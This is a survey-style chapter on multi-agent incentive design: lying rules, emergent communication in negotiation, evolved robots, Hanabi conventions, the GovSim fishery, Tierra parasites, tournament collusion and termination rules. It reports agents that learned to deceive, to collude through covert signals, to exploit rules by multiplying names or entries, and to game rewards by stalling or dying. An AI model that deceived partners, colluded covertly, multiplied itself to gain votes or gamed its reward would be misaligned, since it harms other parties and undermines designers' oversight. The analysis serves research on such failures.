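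A designer can use any of the three kinds of rule described earlier to discourage or prevent lying. A stated rule tells agents to be truthful but adds no penalty for lying. A sanctioned rule fines agents for lies that are detected. An enforced rule blocks false statements but lets agents stay silent. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the assumption that agents can stay silent but cannot lie to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

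When a rule against false claims is enforced, agents can also learn from silence. For example, suppose a seller has an item worth 2, 5 or 8 with equal probability, and a buyer pays what it expects the item to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would pay 5, so a seller with an item worth 8 reveals its value. The buyer then infers that a silent seller's item is worth 2 or 5 and pays 3.50, so a seller with an item worth 5 reveals its value too. The buyer can now infer that a silent seller's item is worth 2. Without enforcement, agents can lie, as some did in Emergence World when pleading for credits.

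### Selfish and prosocial negotiators

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of neural networks to divide up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had a private value from 0 to 10 for each kind of item. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

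At first, every negotiation had a limit of ten turns. The agent that moved first could exploit this by waiting until the last moment to make a lopsided offer, leaving its partner to accept it or get nothing. The researchers therefore drew the limit at random, between four and ten turns.

Agents received one of two rewards. A selfish agent received the value of its own items, and a prosocial agent received the sum of both agents' values. Depending on the condition, agents could see each other's proposals, send up to six symbols from a vocabulary of 11 with no preset meaning, do both, or do neither. Hidden proposals still determined the division, so an agent that accepted one did so without seeing the split. The table gives the share of the highest possible joint reward that the pairs achieved.

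| What the agents could exchange | Selfish pair | Prosocial pair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Symbols and visible proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Selfish pairs gained nothing from exchanging symbols. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, and one agent or the other, at random, took all the items. A classifier trained to guess the second agent's private values from the messages was right 81% of the time for prosocial pairs and 25% for selfish ones, compared with 20% for a baseline without the messages. For the first agent's values, it did little better than the baseline even in prosocial pairs. One prosocial agent had become the speaker and the other the listener, although the task gave them the same role.

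Selfish agents negotiated when they could see each other's proposals, and both reduced their initial demands. This is probably because a proposal binds its sender, since the partner can accept it on the next turn.

Cao and colleagues conclude that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge, which seems too strong. The selfish agents' interests conflicted only in part. If one values cherries and the other peppers, both gain from saying so. The researchers suspect that one-off games made a difference, since nobody could punish a false message later. In an additional test where every pair had the full ten turns, selfish agents achieved 0.74 with symbols and only 0.23 with no channel at all, so the symbols may have helped them. Communication helped prosocial pairs only slightly in the main test, because silent pairs already achieved 0.95.

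### Robots that stopped signalling food

Evolved robots give similar results, using light instead of symbols. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved control programs for robots that had to find food and could emit light. The arena also contained poison that looked the same as food, according to the review *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*. Robots could therefore use light to guide others to food or warn them away from poison.

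Floreano and colleagues evolved 20 separate populations under each set of conditions, with 100 colonies in each population and ten robots in each colony. The conditions differed in whether the robots in a colony were genetically similar and in whether selection acted on colonies or on individuals. Selecting colonies works like the team reward described earlier, since a robot's program spreads if its group does well, while selecting individuals works like individual reward.

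Robot colonies readily evolved useful signals when their members were similar and when selection acted on whole colonies. When the robots were unrelated and selected individually, they evolved deceptive signals, and their colonies performed worse. Several useful signalling systems evolved, some more efficient than others, and once a population had settled on one, a better one could not easily replace it.

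Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, put robots with cameras and blue lights into an arena where they competed for a food source. Selection favoured individual robots that foraged well. Within a few generations the robots had learned to find the food, but they still flashed at random. Since they gathered at the food, most of the light came from there, and other robots could follow it. A robot that flashed while feeding therefore attracted competitors, and selection soon favoured robots that stayed dark near food.

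Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* reports that after about 500 generations, around 60% of the robots never emitted light near food, but around 10% did so most of the time. A third of the robots were strongly drawn to blue light and another third avoided it. The headline fits the 2007 robots better, since most of the 2009 robots withheld information rather than sending false signals.

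The robots never completely stopped signalling near food, because selection against it weakened as it became rarer. When most blue lights are near food, other robots gain by following them, and a robot that flashes there is at a disadvantage. Once few robots flash near food, following a light is little help in finding it, and a robot that still flashes there loses almost nothing. Mitri and colleagues found that new mutations then balanced the weak selection, which left a stable mixture of behaviours.

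### Hanabi and the meaning of a hint

A designer may try to control communication by restricting what agents can say, as in the card game Hanabi. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and the team tries to build a stack from 1 to 5 in each colour, for a perfect score of 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint, which points out all cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. Each hint uses a token from a shared supply, and the team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a wrong card.

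Ordinary Hanabi players infer more from a hint than its literal content. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) gives the example of a player who is told that their leftmost card is a 2. Most players would assume they can play it now, although the hint doesn't include the card's colour.

Christopher Cox and colleagues found a way to inform every other player with a single hint. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) compares the method to "hat puzzles", in which people work out the colour of their own hat from the hats they can see. In a five-player game, each player holds four cards, and the players agree beforehand on a rule that turns any hand into a recommendation numbered from 0 to 7. Numbers 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card", and 4 to 7 mean "discard" the same cards. The players also number the eight kinds of hint from 0 to 7,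 since a hint can give either a colour or a number to any of the four other players.

Ann sees the other four hands, for which the recommendations are 2 for Ben, 5 for Cara, 0 for Dev and 6 for Eve. They add up to 13, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 8, so she gives hint number 5. If hints 0 to 3 are colour hints to Ben, Cara, Dev and Eve, and hints 4 to 7 are number hints to the same players in the same order, then hint 5 is a number hint to Cara, and Ann might point out Cara's 3s. Each of the four players then adds up the recommendations for the other three and subtracts the total from 5. If the result is negative, the player adds 8 until it is between 0 and 7, which gives the player's own recommendation.

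| Player | Sum of the other three | 5 minus that sum | Own recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 5 + 0 + 6 = 11 | −6 | 2 |
| Cara | 2 + 0 + 6 = 8 | −3 | 5 |
| Dev | 2 + 5 + 6 = 13 | −8 | 0 |
| Eve | 2 + 5 + 0 = 7 | −2 | 6 |

Ann had only eight signals to choose from, yet four players each learned which of eight actions to take, because each already knew most of the sum. A limit on vocabulary caps the number of different signals, but what a signal conveys also depends on what the receivers can see and have agreed on.

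Whether agents are gaming the specification when they give permitted messages extra meanings depends on why the designer restricted communication. In the card game Hanabi, working out the implicit meanings of hints is part of the challenge, so this probably isn't specification gaming. It would be specification gaming if a designer limited firms in a market to posting prices to stop them colluding, and the firms used the last digit of each price as a code. Banning messages wouldn't always help, because agents can signal through their moves, as programs did in a 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament.

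### Conventions and other-play

Trained agents can invent conventions without agreeing on them beforehand. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a hint of "blue" coming to mean "play your first card from the left" in self-play, where an agent trains with copies of itself. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) calls such arbitrary conventions "handshakes". They raise the score in training but fail with a partner from another training run, which may have learned to use "red" for the same instruction.

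A game with ten levers shows the problem in its simplest form. Two players who cannot talk each pull a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, the agents settle on one of the nine and score 1. Two agents from separate runs would then match in only one of nine games on average, for an average score of 0.11. If both chose the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, they would score 0.9 every time.

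*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) changes the training so that agents find choices like this. In Hanabi, swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, and with five colours there are 5! = 120 ways to relabel them. During training, the program relabels the colours for one of the partners at random. One agent's "blue" may then reach the other as "green", so a special meaning for blue no longer earns anything. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest value of

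E[ J(π, φ(π)) ]

where φ is a random relabelling, φ(π) is the same policy with its colours relabelled, J is the score of the pair, and E is the average over all relabellings. A convention such as "any colour hint means play that card" survives, because it works whatever the colours are called.

Other-play removes only conventions that depend on the symmetries the designer has listed, and Cui and colleagues point out that finding a game's symmetries is computationally hard. Their method avoids this by training a sequence of agents, each of which learns to play well with the previous one. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) builds on other-play but learns the symmetries, including some that go beyond relabelling. Language models face the same difficulty. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests them on a tiny version of Hanabi with two equally good conventions and a safer option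 with a lower reward.

### Negotiators that drifted from English

Agents that start out with ordinary words can also develop private conventions. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory collected 5,808 written negotiations in which two people divided books, hats and balls. Each person valued the items differently and could not see the other's values. They first trained a model to imitate these conversations, then improved it by reinforcement learning, using the value of its final share as the reward.

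That reward did not depend on whether the messages were in English. When the researchers let both negotiating agents learn, their language drifted away from human language. This is to be expected, since two agents that adapt to each other can give words any meaning that helps them reach a deal. So the researchers kept one agent fixed as a copy of the imitation model, which meant the learner had to write messages that this partner could handle. They also added one round of training on human conversations after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

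The paper, which came out in June, described the drift as a training problem and explained the solution. With that solution in place, the researchers tested the agents on people. Press reports later that summer said instead that Facebook had shut down its agents because they had invented their own language.

The fixed partner created a different problem, because the agents learned tactics that worked on it. They repeated the same demand in different words, or said "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. People found this frustrating and often left without a deal. The best negotiator, which also planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue, averaged 8.3 points out of 10 against the imitation model but only 4.6 against people. The imitation model scored about the same against people (4.7). The best negotiator got better deals when it reached agreement, but it did so in only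 57% of conversations with people, compared with 77% for the imitation model.

The agents also pretended to want items that were worth nothing to them. In one negotiation over four books, two hats and a ball, only the hats had value for the model. It offered the person the ball in return for everything else. When the person refused, it gave up the books as well and kept the hats, which earned it all 10 points and the person 6. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases like this and say that their agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. An agent that simply opens with a high demand and then backs down would produce the same conversation, so the example doesn't show that the model had any idea of what its partner believed.

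### What pretrained language models changed

Language models already share a language, so they can use even a very restricted channel straight away, whereas Cao's agents first had to give meaning to arbitrary symbols. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) tested language models in four classic two-player games in which they exchanged free text, exchanged only numbers, received random numbers, or didn't communicate. In one-shot games, numbers picked by another agent affected the agents' choices, but random numbers presented in the same way did not. But communication didn't reliably produce cooperation. Structured messages tended to reduce cooperation between agents with "selfish" personalities, and the size and direction of the effect varied from model to model.

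Drift from ordinary language can return when developers train these models further. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents started with human language and then trained on a reward that ignored language. The agents still found each other's messages useful, but the messages moved away from ordinary language unless the researchers constrained their grammar and meaning.

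*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) found the same tendency in individual models that learned unfamiliar reasoning tasks by reinforcement learning. Models trained from the same base with different random seeds also became harder for each other to read. The paper proves that limiting this drift also limits the expected reward. If that holds for negotiating agents too, mixing in human conversations, as Lewis and colleagues did, reduces their performance.

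Another approach is to test whether agents still mean the same thing by a word. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026), agents judge the same set of events, and a protocol certifies only the terms they rarely disagree on. Agents then reason only with certified terms and repeat the test later to catch drift in meaning. The protocol reduced disagreement by 72–96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. Agents can still lie using certified terms, because the protocol only tests whether they use those terms the same way.

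### Discussion in a shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents can talk between decisions. In its best-known version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose their catches, the program makes the catches public, and the agents discuss them freely. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

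If each agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so each agent catches 120 tons over twelve months. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 on average. All the agents therefore gain from preserving the fish stock, although each would like a larger share. Talk can be informative here, and public catches also let agents check whether others kept last month's promises.

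Most of the models still failed to sustain the resource. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for the full twelve months in 53.3% of runs, and many weaker models exhausted it in the first month. When the researchers removed the discussion for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs, overuse rose by 22% according to the paper's results, or 21% according to its introduction.

The paper's formula counts a catch as overuse only if one agent takes more than the whole group could sustainably take. If the code follows the formula, five agents could take 20 tons each and empty the lake without any recorded overuse. The 22% figure would then measure how often single agents made very large catches, and a collapse in which all of them took a little too much might not show up in it.

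Talking may have helped because, in most conversations, the agents agreed on a catch limit at or below the sustainable level. GPT-4-turbo classified 54% of the messages as negotiation, 45% as information and 1% as relational, a category that includes excuses and punishment. Those figures come from the results section; the introduction gives 62% for negotiation. A human annotator agreed with the model's labels on 72% of a sample of 100 messages.

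Part of the benefit of discussion may have come from help with arithmetic. Models asked to choose a catch on their own picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Survival increased by four months on average when agents were reminded what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. The experiments reviewed in *PAVE* suggest that more capable models may need discussion less.

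Newcomers also tested the agents' agreements. When a selfish agent that had not seen the earlier months joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer caught a lot at first, then reduced its catch after the others discussed it.

Later studies change parts of this design. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the discussion and the reminder but still shows agents everybody's past catches, so they have to coordinate through their actions alone. *Social Priors* (2026), the most recent follow-up, keeps the discussion and changes who takes part. In its mixed groups, four agents use the same reference model and the fifth uses a version fine-tuned under either a prosocial or an antisocial condition. Each condition has three training runs, with five simulations for each. The fine-tuned agent always has the fifth seat, so the experiment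 can't separate the effect of its training from any effect of the seat.

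## Rules on what counts as one agent

Piatti and colleagues fixed the number of fishers on GovSim's lake at five, so an equal share of the sustainable monthly catch of 50 tons was 10 tons. If one agent could join again under a second name, an equal split among the six names would give each name 8.3 tons and that agent 16.7 tons in total, with no change to the reward or the rules on communication.

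Every simulation needs a rule for which code, memory and property belong to each agent. Agents also need a way to tell each other apart, and a language-model agent needs a description of who it is supposed to be. These choices create incentives. Agents that can run a neighbour's code may do better by carrying less of their own, and any rule that gives something to each agent rewards an agent for counting as more than one.

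### Memory, processor time and death in Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer full of programs that copy themselves. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Thomas Ray (1991) describes starting each run with a single 80-instruction program, the ancestor, in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. He called the programs creatures and the memory the soup. He gave the creatures no score to maximise, but those that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, and random errors supply the variety that selection needs. About one bit flips for every 10,000 instructions executed, and another flips for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

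Each creature has its own processor, with registers that hold a few numbers, such as the creature's address and size, and an instruction pointer that marks the next instruction to run.

A creature owns the block of memory it starts life in and may request one more, where it builds its offspring. The environment's code lets only the owner write in these blocks, but any creature can read and run another's code. Ray compared this to a cell's "semi-permeable membrane". When the copy is complete, the parent executes an instruction that divides the two. The parent then loses the right to write in the offspring's block, and the offspring gets its own processor.

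The "slicer" gives each processor a short turn on the real computer. The number of instructions in a turn is proportional to the creature's size raised to a power p, which the experimenter chooses. Suppose the work of copying is proportional to size, and compare a creature of 80 instructions with one of 40:

| Power p | Turn of the larger creature, relative to the smaller | Which copies itself faster |
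|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | the smaller, by a factor of 2 |
| 1 | 2 times as long | neither |
| 2 | 4 times as long | the larger, by a factor of 2 |

In Ray's runs, creature sizes mostly changed in the direction the exponent favoured. When it favoured small creatures, small parasites multiplied. When it favoured large ones, programs usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run they passed 23,000. In the longest neutral runs, programs stayed near 80 instructions long for at least 178 million executed instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within another one or two million. Creatures could also gain by copying more efficiently. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports that evolution improved their algorithms by a factor of 5.75 in a few hours.

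The "reaper" starts killing creatures when the soup is about 80% full. Newborns join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper always kills the creature at the top. A creature that causes an error moves up one place, unless the one ahead of it has made more errors. A creature that successfully executes either of two difficult instructions can move down one place. Defective programs therefore die early, and the others become more likely to die as they age. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that without the reaper, creatures would live forever and leave no room for new ones. The reaper takes away a creature's processor and its claim to memory, but leaves its code in the soup.

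### How parasites ran their neighbours' code

Tierra's creatures locate code in memory by labels instead of numerical addresses. Two of the 32 instructions serve only as the symbols 0 and 1 in these labels. A call followed by 0011 sends the instruction pointer to the nearest 1100, the complementary pattern. The search is usually limited to 200 to 400 instructions, but it can continue past the edge of the creature's own block.

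The ancestor copies itself in four steps:

1. It finds the label 1111 at its beginning and 1110 at its end, and subtracts the two addresses to get its size, 80.
2. It requests a second block of that size.
3. It calls its copying code, which has the label 1100 and copies one instruction at a time.
4. It divides from its offspring and returns to step 2.

Instruction 42 is the third symbol of the copying code's label. If a mutation flips it, the label changes from 1100 to 1110, which marks the end of the creature. The mutant then calculates its size as 45 and produces an offspring with only the first 45 instructions. This offspring, which Ray named 0045aaa, has no copying code.

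The parasite 0045aaa cannot reproduce on its own. When it is next to a complete creature, it measures itself, requests a block of memory for 45 instructions, and calls the code labelled 1100. The parasite doesn't contain that label, so the search continues into its neighbour's memory, and the parasite's instruction pointer moves to the neighbour's copying code. That code copies whatever the running processor's registers point to. They hold the parasite's address and size, so the code makes another parasite, in a block that the first parasite owns. The copying code then returns the pointer to the parasite, which divides.

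The parasite never writes in its host's memory, so write protection does not stop it. It also uses its own processor time. The parasite harms its host only by competing for space, where it has an advantage because copying its 45 instructions takes much less work than copying the host's 80. Ray typically saw parasites within the first few million instructions of a run.

Parasites could not take over completely, because they needed hosts nearby. When hosts became scarce, the parasites' calls failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and they died. The hosts then recovered, and the cycle began again.

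### What evolved in response

Some creatures with 79 instructions resisted the parasites. When Ray placed one 0045aaa parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame this resistance. It descended directly from 0045aaa, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of one. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same size against the resistant hosts, and none could invade.

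Other hosts, called "hyper-parasites", exploited the parasites in turn. When a parasite calls a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code jumps to the host's own reproduction loop instead of returning the instruction pointer to the parasite. The host's code then loads the host's address and size into the registers, so the parasite's processor makes copies of the host from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

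The survivors were closely related, and some came to depend on each other. A creature with 61 instructions could reproduce only beside a similar one. It jumped to a label at the end of its neighbour, and the instruction pointer had to continue from there into its own first instruction. This let it use shorter labels and a smaller program. Cheaters with 27 instructions then appeared between such neighbours and intercepted the pointer.

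A Tierran creature consists of a block of memory, a processor and a program. In the ancestor, the processor runs the program in its own block. After a hyper-parasite captures a parasite's processor, that processor copies the hyper-parasite's program instead. The slicer, which allocates processor time, still gives the parasite's processor its share, so a designer who counted processors would count the parasite as alive even though its offspring are hyper-parasites.

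The parasites probably weren't gaming the specification, since Ray wanted evolution to produce things he had not designed. They would have been if he had wanted to find out which program copies itself best without help. Preventing creatures from running each other's code would have stopped the parasites, but it might also have reduced variety. In a single comparison, Ray first ran a community of 20 sizes of host for about 30 million instructions, and eight sizes survived. With one type of parasite added, 16 survived, including the parasite.

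### Programs that recognised their teammates

Tierra's environment tracked which program owned each block of memory, but programs in a tournament may have to identify their opponents themselves. In the 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two programs repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then repeats its opponent's last move. In a 2004 rerun with 223 entries, every program played every other, and the one with the highest total score won.

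Axelrod had allowed one program per researcher, but the new organisers invited people to enter more. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) reports that a group from the University of Southampton entered 112 programs, which formed four teams of 28. The press report *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* gave the number as 60, but the figure of 112 comes from the group's own paper.

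The programs could not send messages, so each opened with a fixed sequence of cooperation and defection that its teammates could recognise. A team's leader used one sequence and its helpers used another. When a helper recognised its leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected. Helpers also cooperated with each other and defected against all other programs. The leader played tit-for-tat against programs outside the team.

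Rivals from Graz, Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, published the top scores from the standard league:

| Rank | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN (Southampton) | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS (Southampton) | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL (Southampton) | 110,511 |
| 4 | GRIM, which defects forever once its opponent has defected | 100,611 |
| 5 | OmegaTitForTat (Slany and Kienreich) | 100,604 |

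The winner scored 16% more than GRIM, the best program from outside the team. Rogers and colleagues give a margin of 13% for the league with noise, where the environment sometimes carried out the opposite of the move a program had chosen.

Noise makes recognition harder, because one wrong move spoils the sequence. A longer sequence is less likely to match a stranger's moves by chance but more likely to contain an error. With L moves there are 2ᴸ possible sequences, and the team uses two of them, so a stranger moving at random passes with probability 2/2ᴸ. If one move in ten goes wrong, two teammates both play their sequences correctly with probability 0.9²ᴸ. Lengthening the sequence from three moves to seven lowers the first probability from 25% to 1.6% and the second from 53% to 23%.

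The team therefore used an error-correcting code, a method from telecommunications. It spreads four moves' worth of information over seven, so a program can still read the message if one move is wrong. Teammates then recognised each other 72% of the time, and mistook a random stranger for a teammate one time in eight.

### What the helpers were worth

In each round, both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Over a match of 200 rounds, ignoring the recognition moves, this gives:

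| Match | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperating programs | 600 | 600 |
| Leader against its helper | 1,000 | 0 |
| Helper against an outsider that retaliates | 200 | 200 |

Compared with a field of cooperators, each helper therefore adds 400 points to its leader's score and takes 400 from every outsider's. An 800-point advantage per helper can make up for a leader that plays badly against everyone else. Suppose the best outsider earns 3 per round against other outsiders, and the leader earns only 2.5. With m helpers among 223 opponents, the leader wins if

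2.5(223 − m) + 5m > 3(223 − m) + m

which holds for m ≥ 25. Each Southampton team had a leader and 27 helpers, just enough in this example.

Slany and Kienreich submitted an "emperor" with a supporting army, 11,110 numbered clones in all, but the organisers let only one clone play. By their calculation, 10,000 more clones would have raised their leader's score to 10,096,291, against 2,117,057 for StarSN. They call this an 800% improvement, but the first score is about 4.8 times the second.

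### Which rule was missing

The Southampton programs won within rules that allowed cooperating entries. The University of Southampton (2004) said openly in a statement that the agents could "collude". It is less clear whether they defeated the organisers' intention, since inviting entrants to submit several programs made teams an obvious possibility. The tournament did not limit how many programs one entrant could submit. It also gave the prize to the program with the highest individual score, so a helper's poor result did not reduce its owner's chance of winning.

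In 2005, the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. Slany and Kienreich's team won the league without noise, and Southampton won the league with noise by 5%. The limit therefore reduced the advantage of very large teams but encouraged more researchers to enter small ones. In the league without noise, three of the top four programs belonged to different teams.

A limit also depends on knowing who is behind each entry. In 2004, Slany and Kienreich submitted two of their programs as Constantin Ionescu, an invented student from Timisoara. They used a free Romanian email account and added spelling mistakes to make the message look authentic. The organisers apparently didn't notice. Slany, who taught 750 students a year, pointed out that real people could have submitted the clones.

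Slany and Kienreich prove that no method of inspecting programs can correctly decide, for every pair, whether the two are colluding. They take an arbitrary program M and build a player that runs M and makes the "colluding" moves only if M eventually stops. A perfect detector could then determine whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. The proof matters less in an actual tournament, because matches have a fixed length and organisers can run them and look at the moves. However, the moves alone do not show whether one program was meant to help another. Slany and Kienreich suspected two low-scoring programs in 2005 of helping the winner, then found that the same two also helped their own entry, OmegaTitForTat, by accident.

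Scoring each entrant by the average of all its programs would remove the incentive to sacrifice helpers, because a leader and helper earn a total of 5 in each round, whereas two cooperating programs earn 6. A team could still gain by defecting against all outsiders, but only if it made up more than half of the field. Each member would earn 3 against a teammate and 1 against an outsider, while each outsider would earn 1 against a team member and 3 against another outsider. Southampton's 112 entries were just over half of the field of 223. Slany and Kienreich noticed this and decided it was probably a coincidence.

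Scoring a team by its members' average would not be enough to remove its advantage when moves are subject to noise. In a later test by Rogers and colleagues, five team players faced 18 others, and one move in ten went wrong. The team averaged 2.349 points per round, while the best outsider earned 2.218. These errors led outsiders into cycles of retaliation, but teammates that had recognised each other kept cooperating.

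### What designers tell a language model about itself

Each Southampton program had its role written into its code. With language models, the same model can play every agent in a simulation, and the designer distinguishes the agents by giving each a name, a role and a goal in its prompt. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the surrounding program saves each agent's notes or diary and pastes them into later prompts, as in Emergence World.

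*Echoing* (2025) studies identity failures when language-model agents talk to each other. Each agent's prompt begins with an identity statement and the date, then tells the agent to maximise a "utility score" that determines its commission. Further instructions follow, then a private description of how the score works, which the agent must not reveal. In a hotel-booking scenario, customer agents also receive private requirements. The paper includes several variations of the identity statement for this scenario.

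This layout lets the designer change the identity statement while keeping the goal, instructions and private information the same, then compare what the agents do. If the goal changes too, a difference in behaviour could come from either change. Fine-tuning, as in *Social Priors*, is a different test because it changes the model itself rather than the identity statement.

An identity statement can affect an agent's choices without changing any reward. Suppose a designer tells an agent that its partner in one round of the prisoner's dilemma is a copy of it. If the agent expects the copy to make the same move with probability q, it may reason that cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns q + 5(1 − q). Cooperating looks better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. One objection is that the agent's choice does not cause the copy's, and defecting earns more whatever the copy does. Testing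 whether agents reason this way would require runs with and without the sentence about the copy.

The identity a designer assigns to an agent may also fade during a run. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) measured this by having agents describe themselves repeatedly and comparing each description with the initial one. It converted the texts into vectors and measured the angle between them, which is smaller when the meanings are similar. The descriptions shifted over successive rounds, but a change in how an agent describes itself need not change what it does. For example, a shopkeeper agent could stop mentioning its shop and still charge the same prices.

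Language-model agents with memory have a weakness that Tierra's creatures did not. A Tierran creature could read its neighbour's code without changing its own. When a language-model agent reads a message, the text enters the same prompt as its own notes, and the agent may copy parts of it into its diary. Other agents can therefore influence what its owner writes in the diary even if they cannot edit the file themselves.

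### Identical agents that grew apart

Agents can also become different when the designer gives them no separate identities. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024), agents started with no predefined individual differences but came to differ in behaviour, emotions and personality type through interaction. These differences varied with spatial scale. The agents also produced hashtags and "hallucinations", statements with no basis in their simulated world, and their vocabulary grew as these spread among them.

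The researchers connect this to what they call the Community First theory, in which agents first gather and then develop individuality within the group. Designers usually do the reverse and write the characters before the simulation starts.

Memory alone could produce some of this variety. Suppose several agents never meet, and each starts with one line in its notes about a chat and one about a walk. Each hour, every agent picks a line at random from its own notes, repeats that activity and adds a line about it. After eight hours, every number of chats from zero to eight is equally likely, so two agents in nine will have only chatted or only walked. Fewer than one in a hundred would have done so if they had kept no notes and tossed a coin each hour.

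An experiment can show that conversation causes individuality only if it includes a comparison group of agents that keep notes but hear from no other agents. The effect of spatial scale suggests that contact matters, if distance determines which agents hear each other. Personality type is a weak measure of individuality, since a language model's answers to a questionnaire may depend heavily on the last few lines of its prompt.

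Two agents that run on the same model may behave differently after a week of separate experiences, which makes it harder for a designer to decide what counts as a copy. If one agent breaks a rule, punishing both would be hard to justify, but replacing the one that broke it with a fresh copy would lose what that agent had learned.

### Votes, shares and the incentive to multiply

When agents can reproduce or enter twice, any rule that counts agents rewards them for multiplying. Suppose ten agents split 100 credits equally by name. If one agent has k names and the others have one each, it gets 100k/(9 + k) credits, so a second name raises its income from 10 to 18.2. If each extra name costs 5 credits, the agent does best with four names. It then receives 30.8 credits, pays 15 for the three extra names and keeps 15.8. But if all ten agents do the same, each receives 10 credits and pays 15, losing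 5 credits when it would have kept 10 if nobody had added names.

If each name gets one vote, an agent can gain votes by using more names. Against nine agents with one name each, an agent with ten names has ten of the 19 votes and wins every majority decision. An agent can also use a new name to escape a bad reputation, which stays with the old name.

Tierra's slicer is a formula for avoiding this problem, although Ray introduced it to control selection for size. A family of creatures that occupies M units of memory, with s units per creature, has M/s members. Each receives processor time in proportion to sᵖ, so the family's total is proportional to

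(M/s) × sᵖ = M × sᵖ⁻¹

If p = 0, every creature gets the same time, and a family gains by splitting into smaller members. If p = 1, a family's time depends only on its total memory, so splitting brings no extra time. If p = 2, larger members do better. A society of agents could base votes or shares on the property each agent holds instead of the number of names. Creating more agents would then bring no advantage, but rich agents would control the decisions.

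The evidence for the head-counting problem comes mainly from simple programs. Ray observed selection for small creatures when the slicer favoured them, and the 2004 tournament shows that a large team can win through numbers. Slany and Kienreich's army of clones never played, so its score of ten million is only a calculation. The examples with votes and shared credits are also calculations, and there are only arguments about whether language-model agents would multiply to gain votes.

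Copies of a language-model agent might also be less reliable than Southampton's helpers, which followed fixed code. If the copies come to behave differently from one another, as Takata and colleagues' agents did, some may stop voting with the original. To keep their votes dependable, the original would then have to keep them away from other agents or replace them often.

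## Rules on what ends an agent

Every simulation needs a rule for when an agent ends. The rule may remove a single agent, as Tierra's reaper did, or stop the whole episode when an agent reaches a goal or time runs out. This termination rule changes what the agent is rewarded for, though designers often treat it as a minor detail. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over the steps it lives through, and the rule determines how many steps there are.

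### How an ending acts as a reward

Suppose an agent in a maze receives −1 for every step, which is meant to make it hurry, and +10 for reaching a goal 20 steps away. Falling into a pit two steps from the start ends the episode. Walking to the goal returns −20 + 10 = −10, while falling into the pit returns −2, so an agent that maximises its return learns to walk into the pit.

Another designer wants the agent to stay alive and gives it a reward of +1 for every step. An episode lasts 100 steps, but reaching the goal ends it early. An agent that reaches the goal at step 20 gets a return of 20 + 10 = 30, while one that wanders until time runs out gets 100, so the agent learns to stall.

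In general, let c be the reward per step and B the bonus for the goal. If the agent can reach the goal at step g, die at step d or stall until step T, then the goal is the best choice only if

cg + B > cd and cg + B > cT

Both designers set the bonus at 10, which meets neither condition. The first requires a bonus above 18 with a penalty of 1 per step, and the second requires a bonus above 80 with a reward of 1 per step.

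The problem comes from the combination of the reward per step and the termination rule. If every episode lasted 100 steps whatever the agent did, a constant reward of c per step would add 100c to the return of every policy and leave their ranking unchanged. This calculation applies to agents that learn from their returns, but language-model agents told they can die may behave quite differently.

### Absorbing states and the value of zero

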